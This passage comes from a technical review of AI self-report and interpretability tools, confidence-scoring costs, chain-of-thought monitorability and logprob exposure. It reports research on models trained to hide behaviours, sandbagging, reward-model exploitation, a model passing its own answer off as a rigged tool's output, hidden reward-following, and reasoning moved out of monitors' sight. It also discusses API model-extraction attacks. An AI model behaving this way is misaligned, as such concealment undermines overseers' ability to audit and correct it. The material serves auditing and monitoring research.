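Instead of training a model to report on itself, researchers can leave it as it is and train a second model to describe it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, start with a copy of the original and train it to answer three kinds of question. Each has a separate source of ground truth:

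- **What does a feature represent?** A feature here is a direction in the activations. If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right description might be "city names". An automated labelling procedure supplies the descriptions.
- **What would happen if someone changed an activation?** The researchers carry out the activation patching and record whether, for example, "France" becomes "Italy".
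- **What would happen without part of the input?** They remove a hint such as "Hint: B" and record the new answer.

A copy usually explained the original better than a different model did. After training on the hints, a copy of Qwen3-8B predicted exactly what would happen in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.9% for Qwen without the training. For activation patching, the figures were 64.0%, 54.1% and 5.0%.

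Li, Guo and colleagues call this privileged access, but the objection to *Looking Inward* also applies to the hint questions, because the copy can answer them without the hint. Closely related models described features as well as the copy did. Descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features scored 76.2 out of 100 when they came from its copy, 77.0 when they came from the older Llama-3-8B, and 70.3 when they came from Qwen. Being the same model seems to add little beyond having similar activations.

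The fluent errors here come mostly from the labels the copy was trained on. The original labels scored 43.3 on predicting where a feature would be active, and the trained copy's descriptions scored 45.1. A copy can therefore do slightly better than the labels it learned from, but both leave much of the feature's activity unexplained. A phrase such as "city names" reads equally well whether it fits the feature or only the few examples used to label it.

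### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers free-form questions about a model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers insert an activation into the oracle's input in place of a word and train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know from the original conversation. For example, if a user told a model to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, the researchers take activations from that conversation and train the oracle to answer that the assistant engages the user with paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

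This limits the training to facts that someone can read from the text, while the interesting questions are about what the text doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles of their own and found that rewording a question could change the scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle's answer to a question about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks was that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the case. The question makes such errors more likely because it indicates what kind of answer would sound right. These oracles had a narrow training set, so better ones may make fewer mistakes, but earlier work also found both problems.

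### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built hundreds of fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B, most with one known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks or making errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single LoRA adapter across all these versions to make each one describe its own behaviour when asked, using the implanted behaviour as the ground truth. In a second stage, they trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones. Anyone who receives a new fine-tuned version of the same base model can attach the adapter and ask the model what it has learned.

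The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit to them. An auditing agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best method that reads activations or other internals. The agent could question the model and investigate before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right, so the 59% doesn't measure the accuracy of the models' self-reports.

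The adapter also did well on models very different from those it was trained on. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, which someone could do through a provider's fine-tuning service. A program condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, which included the harmful behaviour in 57.8% of runs, though the reports never mentioned the cipher. In another model, trained to exploit 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score AI responses, the adapter revealed 16 of the behaviours but never the aim behind them.

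The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to make a model claim some behaviours from the training set even when the model has none of them. Two models that did sandbag claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not. A single claim of sandbagging therefore only about doubles the odds that the model sandbags. An auditor can use the claim to decide what to investigate, but then has to test the behaviour directly.

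The models used to train the adapter also affect what it reports. When the researchers added a hundred harmless fine-tuned models to the training set, the rate at which AuditBench models reported their harmful traits fell from 40.5% to 25.6%, although the AuditBench models hadn't changed. The researchers suggest that so many harmless examples biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour.

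### Natural language autoencoders

Nobody needs to know what an activation means to train a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as close as possible, which they measure as

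share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 is perfect. The finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score is measured against the activation itself, so a description can score well without being true or even readable. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on ordinary summaries of text and then penalised it for moving too far from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so they don't seem to rely on a private code between the two copies.

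These tools can reveal a dependency that is missing from the model's text. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The tools' descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the code tool and relied on that answer, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this.

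Editing the descriptions also provides causal evidence. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would end in "rabbit", researchers edited the description of its activations at the end of the first line to refer to a mouse. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. When the added difference was large enough, about half the attempts succeeded, and the couplet usually ended in "mouse" or "house". In another case, the system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The model gave even numbers and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often, although the edit included no instruction to do so.

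Even so, the verbalizer's descriptions of activations contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved, probably because a related but false detail still helps the reconstructor approximate the activation. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this test doesn't reliably identify individual errors. Claims were more often true when they described general themes rather than details, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens.

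A reader can check these claims only because they are about the text. There is no passage to compare with a statement that the model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such statements change when they should. The statements were more common in evaluations than in real use, became rarer in most cases when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and became more or less common when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. The tool is therefore useful for comparing sets of transcripts, but the frequency of the statements doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test, as the researchers warn.

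### When a report follows the wrong variable

All these methods can produce a report that tracks something related to the intended variable rather than the variable itself. Training rewards whatever predicts the score, and a clue in the text is often easier to learn than a fact about the model's own state.

A model can score well on confidence measures by using the subject of a question as a substitute for judging its own answer. For example, a model might get 80 of 100 history questions right and 40 of 100 chemistry questions. If training teaches it to state 80% for every history question and 40% for every chemistry question, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.71, slightly higher than any of the averages in the ConfTuner table. But it has learned only to recognise the subject, so its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either subject.

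An outsider could learn the same rule, and something like this seems to explain part of ConfTuner's success. Li, Wu and colleagues trained their small Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers without access to GPT-4o's activations. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own. This is useful for anyone who wants usable confidence scores, but it means that better calibration isn't evidence of better self-knowledge.

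To expose the problem, the tester has to change either the clue or the variable while holding the other fixed, because the two go together in any new questions of the same kind. In the example, the tester could fine-tune the model on chemistry until it gets 80% of the same questions right, without any further training on confidence, and then ask again. If it still states 40%, the report was following the subject. The tester could also change the clue and hold the variable fixed, for instance by rewording a chemistry question to look like history and checking that the model's accuracy on it stays the same.

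If an introspection adapter's reports don't reflect the trained behaviour itself, they most likely reflect the subject of the fine-tuning data. Shenoy and colleagues took some precautions against this, such as including examples in which a similar request did not trigger the behaviour. A direct test would fine-tune two models on the same questions about fire safety, one with answers that play down the risks and one with sound advice. If the adapter makes both models report playing down the risks, it is inferring the behaviour from the subject.

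To check whether an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder is reading more than the text, a tester can give another model only the transcript and ask it the same question. If both say that the user sounds like a Russian speaker, for example, the claim may be true, but it doesn't show that the tool read anything beyond what the text implies. The tester can then change the activation but not the text, using a kind of change the tool wasn't trained on. Only a tool that reads the activation can give a different answer, and the tester knows in advance what that answer should be.

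## What reporting costs in time, compute and answer quality

Better reports usually require more waiting time, computation, memory or prior training, and a method that needs little of one can need a lot of another. Producing the report might also make the answer worse.

### Four reports on one answer

Suppose a model takes ten seconds to write a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second. The builder could ask the model for a confidence number (about 10 more tokens) or a short explanation (about 100), sample ten more answers and compare them (5,000), or run a probe on activations the model has already computed. The figures below are illustrative.

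| Method | Added time | Added tokens, relative to the answer | Added memory | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.2 s | 2% | almost none | none |
| Explanation | 2 s | 20% | almost none | none |
| Ten samples, five at a time | 20 s | 1,000% | about 0.3 GB | none |
| Linear probe | almost none | none | almost none | graded answers and a training run |

The memory figure for sampling comes from the data a model stores at each token for later attention, about 0.13 megabytes per token in a model like Llama-3.1-8B. The added time depends on how many samples run at once. Ten samples run one after another would take 100 seconds. If the server started all ten alongside the original answer, they would finish at about the same time as it did, and only comparing them would add a delay. The model generates the same number of tokens in every case.

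Comparing the samples takes additional compute. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampling method that needs no access to the model's internals. The method runs a small language-inference model on every ordered pair of answers, so ten samples require 90 checks. This suits short answers, but two 500-token answers will seldom agree in every detail. For long answers, the builder would have to break the original answer into claims and look for each claim in each sample. An answer with 15 claims would need 150 checks across ten samples.

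Having a model state its confidence as a number can take more time and compute than the table suggests. A reasoning model may write several hundred tokens before it gives the number. Copying the answer into a user message reduces overconfidence, but the model then has to read the answer again. Reading is much faster than writing, though, because a model can process existing text all at once. If the score takes two more seconds, a program that waits for it before acting is delayed by that long, while a person reading the answer as it appears may not notice.

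### Predicting what the samples would show

Sampling takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate the whole answer repeatedly. A builder can instead train a probe to predict how much the samples would agree. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does this for individual claims. In its example sentence, "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", only the date is wrong, so a single score for the whole sentence would not show a reader what to check. The probe, SpanUQ, has about 25 million parameters. It reads activations from three layers just past the middle of the model, marks out each claim and gives it an uncertainty score.

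SpanUQ adds less than 3% to the latency of the model's forward pass (one run of the text through the model) and is 10 to 20 times faster than sampling methods. It needs most of its compute before deployment. To create the training labels, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and another model made more than five million judgements about whether each sample supported or contradicted each claim. The training ran on one graphics processor.

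A builder who would otherwise draw ten samples per answer would make up for those 400,000 samples after about 40,000 answers of similar length. At 300 questions a day, that would take more than four months, and changing models would require a new probe.

On Qwen3-14B, the SpanUQ probe reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.808 for the best sampling-based method and 0.593 for stated confidence. The comparison favours SpanUQ because its test labels came from the same sampling procedure as its training labels, and because the sampling and stated-confidence methods gave every claim in a response the same score.

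In a more informative check, human annotators judged 2,000 claims and found 18.6% wrong. Removing the fifth of claims with the highest uncertainty lowered the error rate among the rest to 10.5% with SpanUQ, 16.1% with the sampling method and 16.4% with stated confidence. These rates imply that the removed fifth contained about 55% of the errors with SpanUQ, 31% with sampling and 29% with stated confidence, compared with 20% for a random fifth. Like the samples it learned from, the probe can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

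### Probes for models that grade other models

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler probe on judges, models that compare or grade other models' answers. The probe applies a linear formula to the judge's activations at the last token. They trained it with the Brier score on verdicts known to be right or wrong, then compared it with the judge's stated confidence and with the majority's share of ten sampled verdicts. The table gives the ECE for two of the judges, where lower is better.

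| Test and judge | Stated | Majority of ten | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness questions like those in training, Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Correctness questions like those in training, Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench (new questions), Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench (new questions), Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench (new, easier questions), Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
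| RewardBench (new, easier questions), Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe needed about a tenth of the compute of the majority vote and was better calibrated on the first two tests. It did worse on RewardBench, where its scores underestimated how often the judges were right. Stated confidence did well there because overconfidence does little harm when most verdicts are right.

The probe was hardly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, its AUROC for the Qwen judge was 0.71, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.66 for semantic entropy. For the Llama judge, all three were 0.58. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from putting the scores on the right scale, which the probe could learn from its thousands of graded verdicts. A builder with that many verdicts could instead use them to recalibrate the stated scores, and should probably try that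 first because it needs no access to activations.

The probe also had some help from the text, since the prompt told the judge to express its uncertainty in words before the verdict. The probe needs very little memory. Keeping only the last token's activations takes 0.4 megabytes, while some other methods keep the activations for every token at every layer, which would take about 200 megabytes for 500 tokens in a model with 40 layers of 5,000 numbers each.

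A customer of a closed model can't read its activations, but can run a small open model over its output. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, trained probes on a small model to predict which lines of code from much larger models would need editing. The probes achieved a Brier skill score of about 0.2, meaning their Brier score was about 20% lower than if they had always predicted the average rate of edits. These predictions aren't self-reports, but that may not matter to a programmer who only wants to know which lines to check.

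### Disturbing the text to find weak steps

The builder may want to know which step in a long piece of reasoning to check. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add slight noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. They then measure how much the probability of each token in the finished response changes.

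In one puzzle about football players who swap positions, a Llama model wrote that Claire was now "left midfielder" when she should have been on the right. Adding noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696, but barely changed that of "At", the first word of a later sentence, from 0.252 to 0.248. Token probability alone would have flagged "At", whose low probability meant only that the sentence could have begun in several ways.

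Llama-3.1-8B took an average of 12.79 seconds to write a response. Twenty rounds of random noise added 0.90 seconds, or 7%. A second version, which calculates the small disturbance that would most reduce the probability of the response, added 0.28 seconds, or 2%, but needed about 3 GB more memory.

Twenty passes over a text took 7% as long as writing it once, though they require about as much arithmetic as writing it twenty times. When a model writes one token at a time, the processor spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. A pass over existing text fetches them once for all the tokens. Samples written in parallel also share each fetch, so ten samples totaling 5,000 tokens use less processor time than 5,000 tokens written one after another.

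On maths problems, the calculated disturbance ranked Llama's first wrong step among the 10% most suspicious steps in 45% of flawed responses, against 21% for a method that compares samples and 19% for token probability. Sampling did better on factual errors in biographies, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.89 across three models, against 0.59 to 0.68 for the calculated disturbance. The calculated disturbance also ranks steps only within a response. Its scores aren't probabilities of error, so a builder can't use one threshold for all responses.

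### Returning log-probabilities

Token probabilities should take less extra compute to report than any other internal signal. The model already computes the logits to write the answer, so the serving software only has to normalise them, pick out the most probable candidates and send them. This makes the response larger. A request for the top 20 candidates at each of 500 positions returns 10,000 tokens with their logprobs. The added delay depends on the software and how busy it is, so an operator should time the same requests with and without logprobs.

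This applies only to probabilities from the run that produced the answer. Finding the probability of the same answer after a different prompt requires running the model on the text again.

### Whether asking changes the answer

Asking a model for its confidence at the start of a prompt could affect its answer. A builder who is worried about this can ask after the answer is finished, when the request can no longer change it.

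Asking for a confidence score before the model answers seems to have little effect on answer quality. Zhang and colleagues repeated their eight fixed-answer tasks without the request for a score. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.367 with the request and 0.370 without it. The base models scored 0.405 or 0.413 with it, depending on the prompt, and 0.405 without it. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

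In the base models, removing the request for a confidence report raised the average token-based confidence from 0.569 or 0.596 to 0.617. Asking for a report can therefore slightly change the confidence it is meant to describe. The example scores in a prompt need more care than the request, because changing them also affected the models' accuracy.

*DARMOK* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task, British cryptic crosswords. It describes a system that combines several models to solve the clues and uses their stated confidence to decide which answers to accept. Chatterjee gave 463 clues to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, with and without a request to state and justify their confidence. On the clues that each model completed both times, Gemini's accuracy did not change and Claude's differed by about half a percentage point, well within chance. Gemini gave the same answer with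 and without the request on 98.4% of these clues, compared with 99.7% when it received an identical prompt twice. The figures for Claude were 95.9% and 96.7%.

Explaining the wordplay, which the full prompt also asked for, had a larger effect. A minimal format with only an answer and a confidence level cut the share of clues on which Gemini ran out of time from 25.1% to 15.3%, and Claude's median time from 14.1 seconds to 8.0 seconds.

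But Gemini's answers became less reliable: 90.1% were right, compared with 98.5% before. This was partly because Gemini now answered clues on which it had previously run out of time. But even among the clues it completed in both formats, it lost five correct answers and gained none. Another four answers were probably lost only because Gemini's stated confidence was too low for Darmok to accept them. Chatterjee suggests that a model that has to explain its answer keeps searching until it finds a reading that works or runs out of time. A missing answer does less damage than a wrong one in a system like Darmok, which can retry a clue or ask another model, so the explanation may be worth the delay.

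The clearer cases of harm come from training a model to report better. ConfTuner and the training for locating disturbances, both described earlier, usually made the models somewhat less accurate. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that rewards for accuracy and faithful reasoning conflicted. When added together, they seemed to cancel out, and the model learned little. Some prompts also do harm, such as Hsiao's instruction to argue both sides, which made older models less accurate.

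### The monitorability tax

A model's longest report is often its reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured monitorability, OpenAI's term for how well a second model can use what it observes to predict facts about the first model's behaviour, such as whether the first model used a hint. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, argues that a trace can be useful for this purpose without being faithful to everything the model computed.

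The researchers trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. They then trained each one further with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and tested it at several levels of reasoning effort. At the same level of capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so more of its work can happen in its activations, where someone reading the trace can't see it.

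The smaller model usually needs more computation. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem with 500 tokens of reasoning, and one with 10 billion parameters needs 8,000. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the smaller model uses 1.6 times as much. If the larger model writes 50 tokens a second and the smaller one 200, the larger takes 10 seconds and the smaller takes 40. OpenAI did not account for waiting time.

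OpenAI calls this extra compute the monitorability tax. It also uses the term for the small loss of capability from not using the larger model, which would have done slightly better with the same extra compute. The size of the tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once, one model did not fit the trend, and they measured capability on tasks similar to those used in training.

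A builder can ask a follow-up question when something looks wrong, rather than pay for long reasoning on every answer. The question might be whether the model meaningfully used a hint it was given. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, follow-up questions made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned only briefly at first. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning trace the model produced when answering the follow-up. A monitor that saw only the reply improved less, so follow-ups are less useful to customers whose provider hides the trace.

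Some developers are moving to *latent* reasoning, which replaces the written trace with a small number of internal states and lowers the cost of running the model. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) points out that monitoring then requires another kind of access, such as a probe on the activations.

### Penalties for long reasoning

Developers can also reduce costs by rewarding shorter reasoning during training, and one would expect shorter traces to leave more out. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a LessWrong post, describes a test of this with Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Both models learned to solve maths problems with the reward

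reward = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, z is how many standard deviations the response is above or below the average length of correct responses to the same problem, σ is a function that maps z to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.4, a correct response of average length earns 0.80. A correct response one standard deviation longer earns 0.71, and one that much shorter earns 0.89.

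The researchers then ran the planted-hint test described earlier. The more the penalty had shortened a model's reasoning on maths, the more often the model reported in its trace that it had relied on the hint. Shorter traces were more likely to include this disclosure even before training, but that explained only about 41% of the increase in the most heavily penalised model. The penalised models were also more likely to report using the hint when asked afterwards.

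An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found that length penalties made reasoning less faithful. It searched the traces for words such as "professor", while the newer study had a judge model decide whether the trace presented the answer as depending on the hint. When the newer study scored the earlier paper's models by keyword and placed the hint differently in the prompt, it largely reproduced the earlier result. A length penalty can therefore make models mention a hint in passing less often but admit relying on it more often. This would make keyword searches less informative for monitoring, though having a model read the traces might reveal more.

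Limiting the length of a response may affect a model differently from training it to be brief. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that models mentioned hints much more often when given larger token budgets at run time, up to 90% in some settings, and attributed much of their apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits. It also found that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. A builder who caps reasoning to save money should repeat any hint test under the same cap.

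The length penalty made one model more likely to take shortcuts. Before training with the penalty, Qwen3-4B correctly counted the spelling mistakes in a long text 94% of the time, by checking every word. Afterwards, it was right 84% of the time, and half of its errors came from checking whole paragraphs at once. The difference is based on about 100 attempts per model. Telling the model to think step by step made it check every word again.

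### Choosing a method

Access and waiting time rule out most of the options.

| What the builder can read | Score needed at once | Time for a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Stated number | Several samples, or a small open model that scores the text |
| Text and logprobs | Logprobs | Logprobs for every answer, samples for the doubtful ones |
| Activations | Probe, if there are enough answers to repay the training | Probe for every answer, then samples for doubtful facts or perturbation for doubtful reasoning |

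Whether extra samples are worth their cost depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose an answer costs one cent to generate, so ten more samples cost ten cents. If checking 100 answers this way catches five errors that the model's stated confidence would have missed, the samples cost $10 in total, or $2 for each extra error caught. That is worth paying to catch a wrong drug dose but not a bad film recommendation. A full calculation would also include the cost of reviewing correct answers that the method flags by mistake.

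Running the stronger check only on doubtful answers saves a lot of compute. If a quick first score flags one answer in five and each flagged answer gets ten extra samples, the average is two extra samples per answer. But errors that the first score misses never reach the second check. In the human evaluation of SpanUQ, about 45% of the errors were outside the most uncertain fifth of claims, compared with about 71% when stated confidence was used instead. When a missed error would do serious harm, the builder should run the stronger check on every answer or have a person review them all.

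None of these methods shows what an answer depended on. A builder who needs to know that has to run the edit test, which is practical for a disputed loan decision but not for every answer a service gives.

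## Deciding how much of the confidence scores to expose

A provider can return token probabilities at almost no cost, and customers can use them to judge answers. The probabilities also give outsiders information about the model and its training text. The provider therefore has to decide how many probabilities to return, how precisely, and to whom.

### What outsiders can learn from scores

Suppose a model has a 0.7 probability of completing a sentence with "Paris", 0.2 with "Lyon" and 0.1 with "Marseille". An outsider who sees only the word "Paris" learns very little about the other two. They could repeat the request and count the answers, but they would need about 400 requests to estimate the 0.2 with a typical error of 0.02. Estimating a token probability of 0.001 with a typical error of 0.0001 would take about 100,000 requests. A response that includes the probabilities gives the exact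 figures at once, at every position in the text.

Exposing the scores helps anyone who wants to copy the model, usually by distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first. A second model trained on scores of 0.8 for "lynx", 0.15 for "cat" and almost nothing for "lorry" learns which things look alike as well as what the photo shows, so it may need fewer examples than one trained only on the label "lynx".

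An outsider may also use scores to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on its patients' notes, proof that someone's note was included would reveal that the person was a patient. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) fine-tuned small models on half of a dataset and tested whether token probabilities could distinguish that half from the rest. The difference was clearest on words that were hard to predict, because a model that has never seen the text is unlikely to give them a high probability. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.73 on one collection of clinical notes and 0.87 on another. But the test needs probabilities for text that the outsider supplies, as well as a similar model for comparison, and an ordinary API doesn't give that much access.

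The remaining risk is that an outsider gets the model to write out text from its training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proves that a model can be safe from one of these privacy risks and exposed to the other. Detecting that a text was in the training data depends on how much training raised the model's probability of writing it, while recovering the text depends on how high that probability ended up. If training raised the probability of a private email from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the thousandfold rise might be detectable, but the model would almost never write the email. A famous passage could be easy to recover but hard to trace to a particular book, because the model may complete it whether or not that book was in the training data. A provider whose model passes a test for detection therefore still has to test for recovery.

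For that test, Liu and colleagues use the rank of each token. An auditor who has the protected text checks whether the model ranks each next token first, second or lower. Even with the most favourable sampling settings at every step, the chance of getting the passage in one attempt is at most

Πₜ (1 / rₜ)

where rₜ is the rank of the t-th token. If five tokens have ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4, the chance is at most 1 in 8, so recovering the passage takes at least eight attempts on average. If every rank is 1, a model that always picks its most probable token will write the whole passage on the first attempt.

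### How much a top-K limit hides

In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used API responses to work out the final layer of some production language models, which turns activations into scores. This is now mostly of historical interest, since a single layer is far from a working copy, but it showed that scores could expose part of a model's weights. Researchers have since tried to measure how much protection a provider gets by returning fewer scores. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the usual limit, under which the API returns scores only for the K most probable tokens at each position.

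The hidden tail mass is the total probability of all the other tokens:

hidden tail mass = 1 − Σ p(i), summed over the top K tokens

In the earlier example of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for", with a limit of K = 2 an outsider would see 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the". They would know that the hidden scores total 0.23, but not how that is divided between "your" and "that".

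Nie and colleagues define the ambiguity as the largest distance between any two sets of probabilities that fit the visible scores. They measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here, one set could give the whole 0.23 to "your" and the other could give it all to "that", so the ambiguity is 0.23.

The ambiguity is larger if the API returns raw logits, because the outsider then doesn't know the hidden total either. They know only that no hidden token scored higher than the lowest visible one. The ambiguity becomes

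U_K = (V − K) × exp(τ) / (Z + (V − K) × exp(τ))

where V is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the lowest visible logit and Z is the sum of exp(logit) over the visible tokens. This is the share of the probability that the hidden tokens would have if they all scored as high as the lowest visible one. In the four-word example, Z is 5.78 and the two hidden words could add up to 4.92, so U_K is 0.46, twice the hidden tail mass.

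The gap is much wider with a real vocabulary. Nie and colleagues measured both quantities on Qwen3-0.6B, which has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, after fine-tuning it on school mathematics. At K = 20, the ambiguity averaged 0.908 for raw logits and 0.176 for normalized log-probabilities. Even at K = 100, it averaged 0.809 for raw logits. The ambiguity for raw logits stays high because so many tokens are hidden. If each hidden token could have a ten-thousandth of the visible tokens' combined weight, all the hidden tokens together could have about 15 times that weight.

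The lower figure applies to most services because they return log-probabilities. At K = 20, an outsider would see about 82% of the probability on average. A provider that quoted the 0.908 would greatly overstate how much its limit protects.

### Copying the skill instead of the scores

An outsider who can't reconstruct every probability may still be able to copy the model's behaviour, so Nie and colleagues tested copying separately. Fine-tuning had raised their model's accuracy on the maths problems from 4.0% to 44.6%, and they treated this gain as the provider's private skill. They then trained copies from the same base model and measured how much of the gain each copy recovered.

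| What the copy learned from | Accuracy | Share of the skill recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K scores on the maths questions | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full scores on the maths questions | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 worked answers written by the model | 43.0% | 96% |

Recovery of this skill was 96% from the written answers alone and 103% with scores added, but both figures are close to full recovery and the results varied by about 2.5 points between runs. A provider that sold the written answers but hid all its scores would therefore have protected very little of this skill.

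Top-K scores can give away more than the 12%. Another copy, trained on top-K scores for Wikipedia text, recovered 28% of the skill, compared with 8% for a control that had no access to the provider's model, although it matched that model's probabilities less closely than the control did. The copy trained on full scores for the maths questions matched the probabilities almost perfectly on ordinary text but recovered only about half the skill. Measuring how well a limit hides the probabilities therefore can't show how well it protects a skill.

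Nie and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning needs example solutions. The scores in the table covered only the questions, while the written answers showed each step. When they repeated the experiment with a programming skill, top-K scores recovered 46%, full scores 44% and written programs 100%, so limiting the scores to the top K made no measurable difference.

These percentages probably don't apply to large commercial models. The experiment used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and two narrow skills, and its copies began from exactly the same base, which makes copying easier. It also separated scores from text, but customers who request logprobs from a commercial service normally get both.

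Evidence from outside the laboratory makes the main conclusion, that text is enough to copy a skill, easier to believe. Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns involving more than 16 million interactions from about 24,000 accounts, according to *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending scores, not the calibration study of the same name. Anthropic's API doesn't return logprobs, so whoever ran the campaigns must have relied on text.

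*Caliber* also suggests that scores matter less when the outsider has plenty of examples. When copies of an image classifier were trained on the original's responses to 25,000 images, with no defence in place, they reached about 60.5% accuracy whether they learned from the full scores or from the labels alone.

### What providers return today

OpenAI once returned logprobs for up to five tokens per position, as its *Using logprobs* (2023) describes, and later raised the limit to 20. Logprobs are still an optional output in *Create a model response*, the reference for OpenAI's current API. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to leave them out of any request that has reasoning switched on. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't, so customers can't get logprobs from those two. Customers who want logprobs therefore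 have to give up reasoning and the most capable models in the guide, which doesn't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. These restrictions qualify Hsiao's finding that GPT is the one frontier family that still returns logprobs.

Anthropic provides no logprobs, according to its documentation as cited by Liu and colleagues. Google allows up to 20 per position, according to documentation they also cite, and LangChain, a library for building applications on these services, gives the same range for Google's setting. But Hsiao found that Google had withdrawn logprobs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer should therefore send a test request to the exact model, because a setting can stay in the documentation after a model has stopped supporting it.

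The public evidence doesn't establish that providers withdrew scores to prevent copying, and some failures look like bugs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported errors when they asked GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4 for more than one candidate token per position. GPT-5.4 later returned all 20 candidates, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. OpenAI's service has specific error messages for models that don't allow logprobs, but these users got a general server error, which suggests a fault rather than a policy.

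The rule for GPT-6 is clearly deliberate, but OpenAI's guide doesn't explain it. Security may have been a reason. But the same instruction also tells developers to remove temperature and a related sampling setting, so OpenAI may just be withdrawing low-level controls from its reasoning models. Scores are also harder to interpret after hidden reasoning. Once the reasoning has reached option B, the model will probably give "B" a probability near 1 in its final answer, even if the choice was uncertain until the last step.

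### Returning fewer or coarser scores

A moderate limit on the number of scores does honest users little harm. Someone who wants the probability of the answer the model gave needs only one score per position. A multiple-choice question with four options needs up to four, and the method described earlier, which averages over the digits 0 to 9, needs up to ten. A limit of 20 covers all of these, and a limit of five would affect only the last.

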